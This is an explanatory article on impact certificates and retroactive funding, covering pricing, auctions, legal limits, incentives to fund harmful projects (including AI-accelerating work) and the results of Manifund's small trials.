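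### One certificate from start to finish

Manifund's *Impact certificates* illustrates the whole process with an imaginary project. The version below adds an assumption about who owns the shares that the investor does not buy.

1. **Proposal.** A research team asks for $5,000 to build a model that forecasts pandemics.
2. **Investment.** An investor called Ivan values the project at $6,000 and pays $3,000 for half of it. Other investors pay $2,000 for a third, and the team keeps the remaining sixth.
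3. **Work.** The team spends three months on the model. Investors can trade their shares in the meantime.
4. **Judgement.** The model predicts the course of a new pandemic and helps hospitals prepare. A foundation decides that this was worth $18,000.
5. **Purchase.** The foundation buys all the shares at that valuation. Ivan receives $9,000, the other investors $6,000 and the team $3,000.

If the model had failed, the foundation would have paid nothing and the investors would have lost their $5,000. The team would still have had the money to do the work.

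Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs the grants programme ACX Grants, suggested a different way to set the final price. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he imagines a fund that would grant $20,000 to a proposed AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference instead and it goes well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000.

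Over ten such conferences, grants would cost the fund $200,000 and produce about five successes. Buying five successful conferences at $40,000 each would cost the same, and the investors as a group would break even. Nobody gains financially unless the investors choose better than the fund or can get the work done more cheaply.

The rule works less well for projects the fund would have rejected, though these are the ones investors are supposed to pay for. Suppose a fund thinks a $20,000 project has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $100,000. The expected value is $10,000, so the fund rejects it. An investor who puts the chance at 60% pays for the project, and it succeeds. The rule divides the cost by the fund's original 10% estimate, giving a price of $200,000, twice what the result is worth to the fund. A sensible fund would pay at most $100,000, and investors need to know that before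 they commit their money.

Alexander found many AI safety proposals hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest, so he planned to send them to investors. He also planned to screen out projects that might do serious harm.

### How waiting and risk lower the price

An investor who can earn 10% a year elsewhere will not pay $20,000 today for a 50% chance of $40,000 next year. The most they should pay is

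p × q × R / (1 + r)ᵗ

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, q is the chance that the fund then buys the certificate, R is the price it pays, r is the yearly return available elsewhere and t is the wait in years. The table applies this to Alexander's conference.

| Chance of success | Chance the fund buys | Wait | Return elsewhere | Most an investor should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | none | any | $20,000 |
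| 50% | 100% | 1 year | 10% | $18,182 |
| 50% | 100% | 3 years | 10% | $15,026 |
| 50% | 80% | 3 years | 10% | $12,021 |
| 50% | 100% | 3 years | 30% | $9,103 |
| 80% | 100% | 3 years | 10% | $24,042 |

If the conference costs $20,000 and the fund takes three years to pay, only the investor in the last row should back it. These prices apply only to investors who don't mind risk. Most people would want a higher expected return from a bet that loses everything half the time, unless they could spread their money over many projects.

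Whether the fund buys depends on its own plans as well as on the project. A new director might be more cautious, or the fund might leave the field, as Optimism did with its retroactive rewards. Having several independent buyers would reduce this risk for investors.

*Chaining Retroactive Funders*, by a founder of the early certificate platform Impact Markets, gives a test for whether a deal is possible. The product of two ratios must exceed what a dollar would have grown to if invested elsewhere. The first ratio is the funder's cost of backing the project, including checking it, divided by the investor's cost. The second is the investor's estimate of the project's chance of success divided by the funder's estimate.

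An established charity usually fails this test. If the funder thinks a $1 million project is 99% likely to succeed and the investor thinks 99.5%, the funder will pay about $10,000 extra for certainty. The investor could make $100,000 in a year by putting the same money into an ordinary investment that returned 10%. But if the funder thinks the project has a 10% chance of success and the investor thinks 20%, the funder might pay up to $10 million for a success, and the investor can expect to double their money. Certificates therefore suit long shots that investors know something about that funders do not.

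The article also claims that investors with twice the funder's success rate could wait eight to nine years for payment, even if they could earn 30% a year elsewhere. The calculation is wrong. These investors put in 10 units of money and time for each success and get 20 back, so they could wait only about 2.6 years, the time an investment at 30% a year takes to double. The article mistakenly compares their profit of 10 units with the growth of a single unit.

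The difference matters for research because, in the article's idealised timeline, it takes two or three years to see how other researchers receive a paper and about ten before most of its value is clear.

### Setting the opening price

Alexander's 2022 essay *Impact Markets* works through many of the remaining design choices. Suppose everyone can see that a $1 million project will produce $5 million of benefit. If the founder sells the whole certificate for $1 million, the fastest buyers can resell it for almost $5 million without contributing any judgement. An auction would give that gain to the founder, who might become rich from charity.

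Paying the full value of good work could make it much more expensive. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher on a six-figure salary whose work foundations might value at $10 million a year. Paying that amount could raise the cost more than tenfold without producing any extra research.

As a tentative compromise, Alexander suggested that investors compete by accepting smaller shares of the project. One might offer the $1 million for 25%, and another might win by accepting 21%. If a foundation later valued the project at $5 million, the winner would receive $1.05 million. The founder would keep the other 79% as moral credit but could not sell it.

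Manifund chose an auction. Each investor offers a sum and states a valuation for the whole project. Manifund accepts offers from the highest valuation downwards until it has sold all the shares, and everyone pays the lowest accepted valuation. Suppose a team needs at least $5,000 and receives these offers:

- $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000
- $3,000 at $8,000
- $2,000 at $6,000
- $3,000 at $5,000

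The first three succeed at a valuation of $6,000, and the team raises $6,000. If the offers do not reach the minimum, nobody pays. This protects investors from owning part of a project that never had enough money to start.

### Who may invest and who keeps the profit

A lawyer told Alexander that certificates are unregistered securities. In the United States, founders can legally sell these to accredited investors (roughly, people who earn more than $200,000 a year). Manifund later let other people take part through charitable accounts, from which they could invest or donate money but not withdraw it.

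For legal reasons, Manifund also requires all profits from certificates to go to charity, so people seeking personal profit have no reason to buy them. Most investors are therefore people willing to give the money away, and the market moves influence between donors more than it attracts outside capital. In Alexander's example, an investor who backs a successful conference gains the right to direct another $20,000 of the fund's money, which is useful if people who choose one good project tend to choose others.

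*What happened to impact markets*, a 2026 retrospective from Manifund, suggests using ordinary companies instead. Early funders would buy shares, and large funders would later pay the company a prize or invest at a higher valuation. Company law already settles most questions about ownership and pay. But many AI safety organisations are nonprofits, which have no shares to sell.

### Resale

If investors can resell certificates, they can get their money out before the final judgement. The price also gives outsiders some idea of how a project is going.

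A critic in *Certificates of Impact [Paul Christiano; Link]* objected that certificates resemble money more than ordinary goods because they stay in circulation instead of being used up like food or fuel. A loss of confidence could therefore bring many old certificates onto the market. A buyer can reduce this danger by "consuming" a certificate, which means publicly giving up the right to resell it.

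Another reader of Christiano's proposal suggested a version in which anyone could take over a certificate by paying more than its last price. The previous owner would get their money back, and the person who did the work would receive the increase. This would prevent speculation, but it would also remove investors' profit motive for funding unfinished work.

Most certificates may be worth too little for regular trading. According to *A fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and impact markets generally*, most projects on GiveWiki, the successor to Impact Markets, would need $10,000 to $100,000 to get started, and even the most successful would rarely be worth more than $1 million to $10 million. GiveWiki stopped using certificates partly for this reason.

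### Who gets the credit

A team has to decide how to divide ownership of its impact before it can sell certificates. Christiano and Grace (2015) argue in *Implicit causal accounting vs. Explicit causal accounting* that an explicit division could help people decide whether to give a project their time or their money. They also warn that it could lead people to do less altruistic work.

Dividing the impact of a short article among its contributors is easy. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* assigns 1% of its impact to a colleague who reviewed a draft. A research paper may also depend on an earlier method, donated computing time and months of advice from a supervisor. Unless all the contributors agree on their shares, two of them may sell the same result to different buyers. A public register would help buyers spot double sales, but somebody would still have to settle the disputes.

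Another question is what a buyer can claim to have done. The inventor of a malaria drug cannot sell a reputation for being a brilliant biologist, and Alexander expected people to be angry if a billionaire claimed credit for a water pump that a child in Kenya had built. One of his solutions was to sell only the credit for funding a project.

### Buyers at successive dates

The value of research may not be clear for ten years, but few investors will wait that long. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* proposes a series of buyers. One funder might buy a paper's certificate once other researchers have read the paper, and years later another might buy the certificate from that funder.

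Suppose a funder will pay $100,000 in ten years if a paper proves important. The paper has a 40% chance of being finished and well received within three years, and then a 50% chance of proving important. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year would pay only about $1,450 for the certificate now. If the paper is finished and well received, a second funder who wants only 10% a year could buy the certificate in year three for about $25,700. Expecting that sale, the investor could pay about $4,670 at the start. The opening price rises only because the second funder accepts a lower return than the investor.

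Each buyer also has to cover the losses on projects that fail before resale. The article suggests that if one project in five fails between two sales, the second buyer might pay 120% of the first buyer's price. But the first buyer would need 125% to break even, and more to make up for the wait.

Companies could join such a chain by promising to buy useful research if they become rich. In the article's example, makers of cultured meat commit part of the proceeds from a future share sale. Investors could then pay for open research that the young companies cannot yet afford.

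A founder of Impact Markets has also described paying for alignment work only if humanity survives to a given date, such as a year from now or a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The platform's founders tried for about two years to set up something like this but found no retroactive funders after FTX collapsed.

Humanity's survival would be little evidence that any particular project helped, so the funder would still have to work out whose research did. Making payment conditional on survival also gives a selfish investor little reason to care about survival, since shares and bonds would also be worthless if everyone died. The wait for payment is a bigger obstacle. Discounted at 10% a year, a certain payment of $40,000 in 20 years is worth about $5,950 today.

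### Hypercerts

Hypercerts put claims like these on a blockchain. Each one records what the work was, when it took place, who contributed and what rights the owner has. Gitcoin's *Retroactive funding ecosystem* explains that owners can split, merge and trade them. Hypercerts use ERC-1155, a standard for tokens on Ethereum.

The format can be used with different funding methods. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* recommends it especially for retroactive payment, in which people in effect borrow against money they expect to receive later. The blockchain can show who issued a claim and who owns it now, but not whether the claim is true.

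Gitcoin envisions a market in which investors buy hypercerts before anyone has proved a project's impact. There is little public evidence that investors have used hypercerts to fund AI safety research.

The best-known earlier sale was in May 2021, when the health charity Noora Health auctioned a unique blockchain token linked to its work. According to Leo's (2023) EA Forum entry, the investor Paul Graham won with a bid of 1,337 ether, then worth $5.23 million. Graham had long supported the charity and was paying for future work, so the sale was closer to a donation than to a retroactive purchase.

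### What funders might gain

Funders could save time by looking only at finished projects. Alexander points out that penicillin obviously worked and flying cars obviously did not. But Grugett, commenting on a description of impact markets, said that impact is often very hard to measure even afterwards. Estimating the benefits of a deworming programme to within a factor of ten takes careful data collection, and certificate sellers can spend money making their project look good. The impact of safety research is usually hard to measure too, since the work may take years to prove useful.

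Investors may also know things a distant foundation does not. A former colleague might know that an unknown researcher is unusually good, while a foundation could spend more checking a $20,000 application than the grant is worth.

Certificates would also reward people who spot good projects early. Donors now often wait, hoping somebody else will pay. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), an essay from Manifund, estimates what early funders of Timaeus, an AI interpretability group, might have earned. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The essay credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, a 53-fold return that would have turned Manifund's $143,000 into $7.6 million.

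That figure is too high even on the essay's own assumptions. The essay assumes that funders buy the same fraction of the project each year, but ignores that later sales dilute the first funders' share. If the fraction was 20%, sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have roughly halved their share and reduced the return to about 27-fold. The size of a grant also reflects what Coefficient Giving expects from Resolution in future, so it is a poor measure of what Timaeus had already achieved.

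### Could certificates be 60 to 11,000 times as efficient?

The founders of Impact Markets published an estimate that impact markets might be 60 to 11,000 times as efficient as ordinary grants, with a median of 500. They listed several savings, including a fivefold to tenfold gain from not paying for failures and a twofold gain from spending less time on evaluation. One of the founders thought a model that multiplied such gains together was likely to overestimate the total because it ignored bottlenecks.

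Most of what a funder saves by not paying for failed projects disappears once investors raise their prices to cover those failures. If one in ten $20,000 projects succeeds, investors spend $200,000 for each success. A fund that paid them only $20,000 would save a great deal once, but the investors would lose $180,000 and stop investing. If investors profit on average, their money does not add to total funding in the long run, because the funders eventually repay all of it.

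The remaining gain comes from choosing better projects. In an example from Alexander, a quarter of $1 million projects succeed, so a foundation spends $4 million per success. An investor who is right twice as often spends $2 million per success. Even if the investor took no profit, the foundation would only double its efficiency. Where one project in ten succeeds, an investor who never made a mistake could improve efficiency tenfold.

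The savings on staff are smaller. Coefficient Giving will make about $23 million in AI grants per grantmaker in 2026, so even a grantmaker who cost $500,000 a year would add about 2% to the cost of the grants. For very small grants, evaluation might cost as much as the grant itself, so removing it would double efficiency. But investors have to evaluate projects too. Funders can also earn interest while they wait to pay, but investors give up the same interest and will charge for it.

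If investors were perfect and took no profit, and evaluation cost nothing, funding would therefore be about 20 times as efficient. Reaching even the bottom of the published range would also require the successful projects to be three times as valuable as those that funders find now, and reaching the median estimate would require them to be 25 times as valuable. A single overlooked project might be that valuable, but it is hard to believe that a whole budget of projects would be.

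In a more realistic case, Alexander's investor is right twice as often as the foundation. If the foundation pays after two years and the investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the investor needs at least $2.42 million for each success. The foundation would pay up to $4 million, so at the midpoint of $3.21 million it would get about 25% more for its money. Even this gain depends on finding investors with much better judgement than the foundation, and in 2024 Manifund reported that it had not yet found a use for certificates that led to better funding decisions.

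## Why retroactive payment can reward harmful projects

Impact certificates can also draw money to projects that make the world worse, because an investor shares in the reward if a project succeeds but loses only the money put in if it ends in disaster, however many people it hurts. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt concluded, without much confidence, that launching impact markets would do more harm than good. Dawn Drescher, a founder of the platform Impact Markets, had already named the problem "distribution mismatch", because the range of profits an investor might make does not match the range of effects a project might have.

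### The argument step by step

The argument of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt runs as follows:

1. Retroactive funders pay for projects that turned out well and pay nothing for the rest.
2. Nobody charges certificate owners for harm. The certificates of a project that caused a disaster are worth the same as those of a project that achieved nothing, namely zero.
3. Investors who want a profit care only about what funders will later pay, so they treat every harmful outcome as if it were neutral.
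4. They will therefore back a project that might do a lot of good, even if everyone expects it to do more harm than good on average.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 of harm.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Value of the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | +$1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Harm | 90% | −$500,000 | $0 |
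| Average | | −$350,000 | $100,000 |

If the project costs $60,000 to run, investors can expect a profit of $40,000, leaving aside the wait for payment. Even if the possible harm were a thousand times greater, making the average effect about −$450 million, the certificates would still be worth $100,000.

The same incentive affects how a team carries out its work. Suppose this team could run a safer version that was certain to do $80,000 of good. The world would be $430,000 better off on average than with the original project, but the certificates would be worth $20,000 less.

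Retroactive payment can also reward harmful projects that are likely to succeed. Alexander imagines a $1 million malaria programme that will probably do $5 million of good but has a 25% chance of giving people cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. On average, the programme does more than $20 million of net harm, but investors would still expect to receive $3.75 million for their $1 million.

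### Why AI projects are especially exposed

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on human-made catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and engineered viruses, and about efforts to expand the effective altruism movement. In these fields a well-meant project can publicise dangerous information, run a dangerous experiment, bring powerful AI closer or intensify competition between AI companies.

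In the discussion under their post, Ofer argued that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing such a catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher found this view unusual, since most articles about these risks could cause harm in only a few ways. Drescher's point is convincing for a typical research paper, but less so for a project such as founding an AI company, where the possible benefits and harms are both enormous.

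Ofer used OpenAI as an example. Even if everybody in effective altruism had thought that founding it was a mistake, investors who saw a 10% chance of some funder later paying $1 billion for its certificates would have valued them at about $100 million.

Mistakes are also hard to correct in this field. One participant in the discussion noted that a startup usually grows if its product is good and closes if it is bad, and that people it harms can sue. A single publication or experiment can do lasting damage even if the project behind it never grows. Ofer added that researchers seldom criticise each other's work in public, and that a public warning about a dangerous experiment may draw attention to how to do it.

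### The least careful buyer sets the price

A certificate is worth what the most enthusiastic buyer will pay for it. Careful funders can refuse to buy a harmful project's certificates, but their refusal hardly affects the price if investors expect somebody else to buy them.

Suppose each funder has a 2% chance of wrongly judging the project in the table a good idea and paying $1 million if it succeeds. With only one possible funder, the certificates are worth about $2,000. With 100 funders who make their mistakes independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will buy, and the certificates are worth about $87,000. Many independent buyers protect investors if one fund changes its plans, but they also make payment for harmful projects more likely.

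According to a critic in *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, the price of a harmful project's certificates will fall to a tenth of what it would otherwise be only if investors see less than a 10% chance that at least one funder will approve of the project. With 100 funders, each could mistakenly approve only about one in 950 harmful projects.

Drescher replied that few investors would stake much on a funder who might never appear. Investors in unpopular certificates would pay very little for each one, as people do when they buy domain names hoping to resell a few. Waiting lowers the price further. If the buyer might take ten years to appear and investors could earn 30% a year elsewhere, the $87,000 falls to about $6,300. This argument is more reassuring about projects that are expensive to run than about an article that someone can write in a week.

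### Paying no more than a project was worth beforehand

The founders of Impact Markets proposed that funders pay according to a project's *ex ante* value or its *ex post* value, whichever is lower. The project in the table had an *ex ante* value of −$350,000, so its certificates would be worth nothing even if it succeeded. Investors who expected funders to follow this rule would not invest in it.

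Taken literally, the rule would also discourage harmless projects. Alexander's conference had an even chance of producing a result worth $40,000, so its *ex ante* value was $20,000. If the fund paid only that much for a success, investors would get back $10,000 on average for every $20,000 they put in. A funder could avoid this by using the *ex ante* value only to decide which successful projects had been worth attempting, then paying those in full and the others nothing.

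Even then, funders who know that a project succeeded tend to overestimate how likely success was. In the example, the project would have been worth attempting if its chance of success had been more than one in three. The true chance was 10%, but a funder looking back at a success might easily put it at 40% and pay the full $1 million. Funders could guard against this by recording their estimates before the project starts, but they hoped to leave that forecasting to investors.

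Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also doubted that funders would follow the rule. "Buy impact that you like" is much easier to explain than the rule, and anybody with money can become a funder. If the market also sold certificates for recruiting new funders, people could profit by bringing in careless ones.

A team could also get approval for a safe project and later add something risky. The founders answered that a certificate covers only the work it describes. Ofer replied that a vague description, such as starting an organisation, could cover almost anything. The founders accepted that organisations were a poor fit for certificates and preferred finished items with clear owners, such as papers and articles.

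Alexander conceded that checking for danger undermines part of the purpose of certificates, which was to spare funders from predicting what projects would do. But he thought it would be easier to judge whether a project could do serious harm than whether it would work. This may not be true of much AI research. Researchers can show that their method works long before anyone knows whether AI companies will use it to build more dangerous systems.

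### Collateral

Another approach is to make investors or project teams pay for harm. A commenter, harsimony, suggested that participants deposit money before a project starts. They would get it back unless a retroactive funder decided the project had done more harm than good. Deposits could start small and increase until harmful projects became rare.

The deposit can be smaller than the harm. In the example, participants would lose it 90% of the time, so a deposit of about $111,000 would eliminate their expected profit even if the project cost nothing to run.

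Rare disasters require much larger deposits. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. On average, it does almost $10 million more harm than good. Since participants would lose their deposit only once in a hundred times, the deposit would have to be $10 million to deter them. Few research teams could raise that much, and requiring it of everyone would stop much useful work.

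The market would therefore need a different deposit for each project, and somebody would have to estimate the possible harm in advance. One commenter objected that this brings back the central forecasting that certificates were supposed to replace. The penalty would also depend on how dangerous a project looked at the start, even if the damage was far greater.

Investors might also move to a competing market that required no deposit. Another commenter replied that investors would find no buyers there, because altruistic funders would stay with the safer market. This reply depends on all the large funders agreeing about which projects are dangerous.

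### Compulsory insurance

One proposal would require anyone selling a certificate to hold insurance that covers the full cost of any harm the project does. A trusted board would assess the harm afterwards, and insurers would set their premiums by predicting the board's decision. This would leave the forecasting to people with money at stake.

In the first example, a fair premium would be $450,000, far more than the $100,000 investors could expect to receive. In the rare-disaster example, it would be $10 million. Neither project would go ahead. A harmless project would pay little more than the insurer's costs. Drescher liked the idea, partly because it would give somebody a financial reason to audit certificates properly.

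The team has to buy the insurance policy before it starts work. One commenter imagined a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. If the team waits until it has saved the life, the danger has passed and insurance is cheap. But many people who do useful work don't know at the start that they will later want to sell a certificate. The market would have to turn them away or assess the original danger in hindsight, which would bias the assessment.

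Insurance also works only for harm the insurer can afford to pay for. An insurer with $100 million could collect premiums for years on projects that might do $100 billion of damage, and then go bankrupt when one did. Insurance can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Why short selling does not help

Critics of a company can bet against it by short selling, which means borrowing its shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. It may seem that people who think a project is harmful could push down the price of its certificates in the same way.

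Ofer explained why this fails. The certificates in the first example have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million, so $100,000 is the correct price. A critic who sells them short for $80,000 makes $80,000 in nine cases out of ten and loses $920,000 in the other, for an average loss of $20,000. The critic is right that the project is harmful, but can't profit from predicting the harm because the certificates' owners never pay for it.

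Short selling can help if critics can change a funder's mind. A critic could sell the certificates short for $100,000 and then publish evidence that the project had been reckless from the start. If every likely buyer then refused to pay, the price would fall to zero and the critic would keep the $100,000. Drescher hoped to attract such investigators. They would be most useful against projects whose dangers are easy to document, and least useful where publishing the evidence would itself be dangerous.

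### Refusing to list risky projects

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were most worried about markets that accepted risky projects and decentralised markets that nobody could shut down. The founders had considered putting certificates on a blockchain but chose an ordinary website, partly for safety. They could delete any certificate or, as they put it, "pull the plug at any time".

Closing a successful market would be harder than this suggests, because it would wipe out the holdings of people who had invested in good faith and might lose the organisers money. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt saw a similar conflict of interest in creating a market. Founders who could later sell certificates for having created it would profit if it did good but lose little if it did harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommended paying founders only in advance.

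Whoever runs the market also has to recognise dangerous projects. One of the founders suggested accepting forum posts on AI safety but excluding those with hazardous information. Ofer replied that this assumed hazardous posts could be identified, which is the difficult part. A market could exclude AI altogether and cover only subjects such as global health. This would avoid most of the danger but make certificates useless for funding AI safety.

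### Prizes, startups and ordinary grants

The founders replied that much of the risk already exists, since anybody with money and a large Twitter following can offer a reward for "AI safety papers or how-tos for growing viruses". They argued that prizes also reward people for results without charging them for damage, and that long-running prizes have not routinely led to catastrophes.

Austin Chen made a similar point about startups, whose investors can lose no more than they put in, and said that many companies do harm that their owners never pay for. Another commenter noted that the law once held owners responsible for all of a company's debts. Countries limited this liability because it discouraged people from starting businesses, and certificates might encourage new charitable projects in the same way.

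These replies show that certificates are not uniquely dangerous, but they do not show that adding more of the same incentive would be harmless. Ofer answered that certificates would pay for things that investors cannot profit from today, such as an aggressive recruitment campaign or a list of the world's most dangerous virus experiments.

Ordinary grants share several of these weaknesses. Recipients seldom have to pay for harm they cause, and funders find the effects of AI research just as hard to predict. Grants are also subject to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone and the one who most overrates an idea may go ahead with it. For example, a team with a dangerous project can apply to 20 foundations and needs only one to approve it.

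Somebody at that foundation has to believe the project will do more good than harm, but with certificates, perhaps nobody does. Investors can fund a project they expect to be harmful, and if it succeeds, the eventual buyer sees only the success.

Ofer suggested comparing what the same money would do as retroactive funding and as ordinary grants. If funders set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years, some projects will go ahead that no funder would have chosen in advance, and others will lose the grants they would have received. The market is worth having only if the new projects are better than the ones they replace. The new projects will include excellent ideas that funders overlooked and ideas that funders had good reason to reject.

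How many harmful projects get funded depends partly on who invests. On Manifund, where all profits go to charity, most investors are donors. They would usually consider the possible harm as well as the profit, though some might accept a risk to strangers for the chance to direct a much larger sum to a cause they consider vital.

### Could public goods funding speed up AI?

MakoYass, who was helping to build a certificate market, raised a separate concern in a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*. Progress in AI depends largely on new knowledge and better software, which are public goods once published, so a market that pays for public goods will also pay for AI research. MakoYass expected the existing designs to make the problem of controlling advanced AI worse overall.

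Retroactive payment could reward harmful projects even if every funder judged past results accurately. Suppose a free program makes it cheaper to train AI models. Thousands of researchers benefit within a year, and a funder who measures this correctly will reward the programmers. Any harm from more powerful AI might come much later. MakoYass thought investors would give most weight to the next two years and almost none to anything more than 20 years away. The argument applies equally to Gitcoin's quadratic funding and Optimism's rewards, since both have supported a lot of open-source software.

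In *Would (myopic) general public good producers significantly accelerate the development of AGI?*, a question posted on LessWrong, the market's developers said that they might abandon the market if the answer was yes. Some of them doubted that more funding would make much difference, because companies and universities already seemed to be releasing the code and knowledge that AI needs. The poster worried that this impression was misleading, because outsiders see only what companies publish.

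The effect has probably been small so far, because Gitcoin has distributed very little through quadratic funding compared with what companies spend on AI. The danger is greater for valuable ideas that take almost no effort to write down. Ofer gave the example of a forum post containing a major insight into how to build artificial general intelligence. Its author might earn nothing from publishing it today, but could sell a certificate for it.

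MakoYass suggested refusing certificates to any work whose possible long-term harm was too large to cover with fines. This would be hard to apply to AI software, since the same tool can help both people who study a model's safety and people who want to make it more powerful.

### Has it happened?

No published account of a certificate trial reports that investors funded a seriously harmful project. The nearest case comes from the 2022 Impact Markets contest, which rewarded forum posts. One organiser thought the riskiest entry was an essay on the future of nuclear war, because its speculations might give ideas to people who wanted to do harm. The organiser had not yet read the essay closely and thought it might also be the most valuable entry.

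By 2023, Drescher thought the dangers were severe but very unlikely. *A fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and impact markets generally* expresses confidence that moderators could keep harmful projects off the founders' own platform, but acknowledges that someone with worse intentions could copy the platform. By then the founders had given up certificates for other reasons, so they never tested their safeguards on a large market.

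The trials that took place were small and closely supervised. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* describes one that paid $31,000 to 18 forecasting projects in 2023. Forecasting is a fairly safe subject, and a trial with a few known funders cannot show what happens when a careless buyer might appear years later. Even if one project in a hundred were seriously harmful, a trial of 18 projects would have an 83% chance of including none.

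## What happened when impact markets were tried

Manifund's two completed trials with outside investors paid out about $47,000 in total, less than many single grants in AI safety. The trials were too small to settle whether a large impact market would work, but they show that one is hard to start. The organisers had to find, at about the same time, teams with projects, investors who would pay early and retroactive funders who would pay later.

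### The first purchases

In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace ran the Impact Purchase, buying certificates for work that people had already done. This tested whether buyers and sellers could agree on what past work was worth, but not whether certificates would attract investors, because the sellers had already funded the work another way. Manifund later described the efforts before its own as "a few small experiments with retroactive funding".

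The founders of Impact Markets also started without investors. Their 2022 contest paid for posts on the EA Forum. They did all the buying and moderated the entries themselves so they could spot problems early. If the contest went well, they planned to increase the prize money with each new contest and then move on to other kinds of work.

*Toward Impact Markets*, an early plan for the platform, calls retroactive funders the "backbone" of the market. After FTX collapsed, the founders could not find any. Some regrantors were interested, but that was not enough. The platform became AI Safety Impact Markets and later GiveWiki, which dropped certificates. So the trial aimed most directly at AI safety failed for lack of buyers, before anyone could learn whether its investors had good judgement.

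### The 2023 forecasting round

Manifund did better at first because it had a buyer from the outset. Alexander promised to spend $20,000 to $40,000 on forecasting projects about six months after investors had backed them. Only accredited investors could take part, and they put $33,220 into 18 projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*. Five judges, including Alexander and Austin Chen, then valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy its certificates at the median valuation. (Manifund's own review of the year counts 20 projects and $30,000 in prizes.)

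At those prices, investors lost money on every project but one. Alexander and Chen thought this was unfair to two projects they especially liked, so they raised their offers for those two by $10,000 in total. Three projects then made a profit. The table shows those three and one that made a loss.

| Project | Investors paid | Investors were due |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
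| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, which calculates how much to bet on the prediction site Manifold | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of how well people forecast long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The three profitable projects accounted for about 83% of the final $31,125. Some of that money went to founders who had kept shares in their own projects. Excluding the two largest of these payments, investors as a group lost at least $6,400, or 19% of what they put in.

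The higher offers also make the result hard to interpret. Chen had invested in Manifolio, judged it and helped decide to pay more for it, and he co-founded the site it was built for. Alexander disclosed all this and pointed out that Chen was still giving away money overall. But two of the three profits came from the organisers overruling their own formula, and investors in a larger market could not rely on that.

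Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. His main complaint was that he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, which he called "pretty damning" because investors were supposed to find projects the final funders would value. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidies for betting markets on Polymarket, and the judges could not see why more of these were needed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of forecasts, but its founder built it anyway and the judges valued it at $6,000.

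Chen was more generous, at 6 out of 10. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he noted that a relative of the Polymarket project's founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000, so that investment was weak evidence of what outside investors wanted. Excluding that project, investors had paid about $26,000 for work valued at $21,000 to $31,000. Even so, the round made Chen think early projects might do better with an organisation that chose them carefully than with a competitive market.

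Some of the bad results came from prices the teams had set themselves. The founder of the Base Rate Times valued it at $20,000, so anyone who had invested at that price would have lost 70% of their money. Max Morawski, who taught the Maryland classes, set his price too low. He expected about 10 students and got 60, but he had sold the whole project for $300, so the entire $7,500 went to his investor. Alexander offered to cover some of his other expenses.

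### Judging after six months

The judges still had to estimate long-term effects, even though retroactive funding is supposed to be easier because the funder can see what happened. After six months, they could see that 60 students had come to Morawski's classes, but not what the students would go on to do. Alexander sketched a calculation in which a few of them later gave generously or took up useful careers, which put the classes' value at about $100,000. Most of the judges chose a value between $5,000 and $10,000.

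The judges disagreed even more about Devansh Mehta, who was still building a market in impact certificates for investigative journalism in India. Four recommended fairly low sums, the fifth recommended $50,000, and the median was $1,000. Alexander felt the trial had failed Mehta, because the judges had to make the kind of prediction that certificates were meant to spare them. He let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

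One reader suggested that funders publish a first impression of each project before anyone invested. A brief warning that nobody wanted more Polymarket subsidies could have saved $8,000. Alexander replied that an earlier ACX Grants round had drawn 500 applications, and writing a note on each would take longer than judging them as usual. The reader then proposed charging investors for the notes, so that funders would write only those somebody needed.

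### Essays and community projects

Manifund next tried certificates on an essay contest about AI, run by Open Philanthropy with $225,000 in prizes. Writers could sell a share of any prize they won. A writer with a one-in-five chance of a $10,000 prize could sell the whole claim for $2,000 and avoid the risk of getting nothing. Manifund approached the organiser too late to make certificates an official part of the contest. It then contacted the writers directly, and most declined. Five essays got certificates, and none won. Manifund rated this attempt 2 out of 10 and noted that investors came in only after the writers had finished, so their money could not have paid for the work.

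A second contest, with the newsletter ChinaTalk, offered $6,000 for essays containing bold predictions about China. This time Manifund was an official partner, but no investors took an interest and the certificates confused the writers.

The Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of the prediction site. Manifund used it to test three changes to the rules:

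- **Monthly offers.** Judges valued the projects once a month so that teams and investors would get feedback sooner. Their comments were useful, but they counted only work already done. Owners expected more later, so nobody accepted an offer before the final round. The judges also lost interest, and the last valuations came a month late.
- **Automatic trading.** A program stood ready to buy and sell certificates, so traders no longer had to find each other. Trading increased, but prices were too high, because people who thought a project was overpriced could not bet against it unless they already owned shares.
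- **No auction.** Each team named the sum it wanted and the share it would sell. This was meant to be simpler, but a team that asked for too much could end up with nothing, and people were more confused than before.

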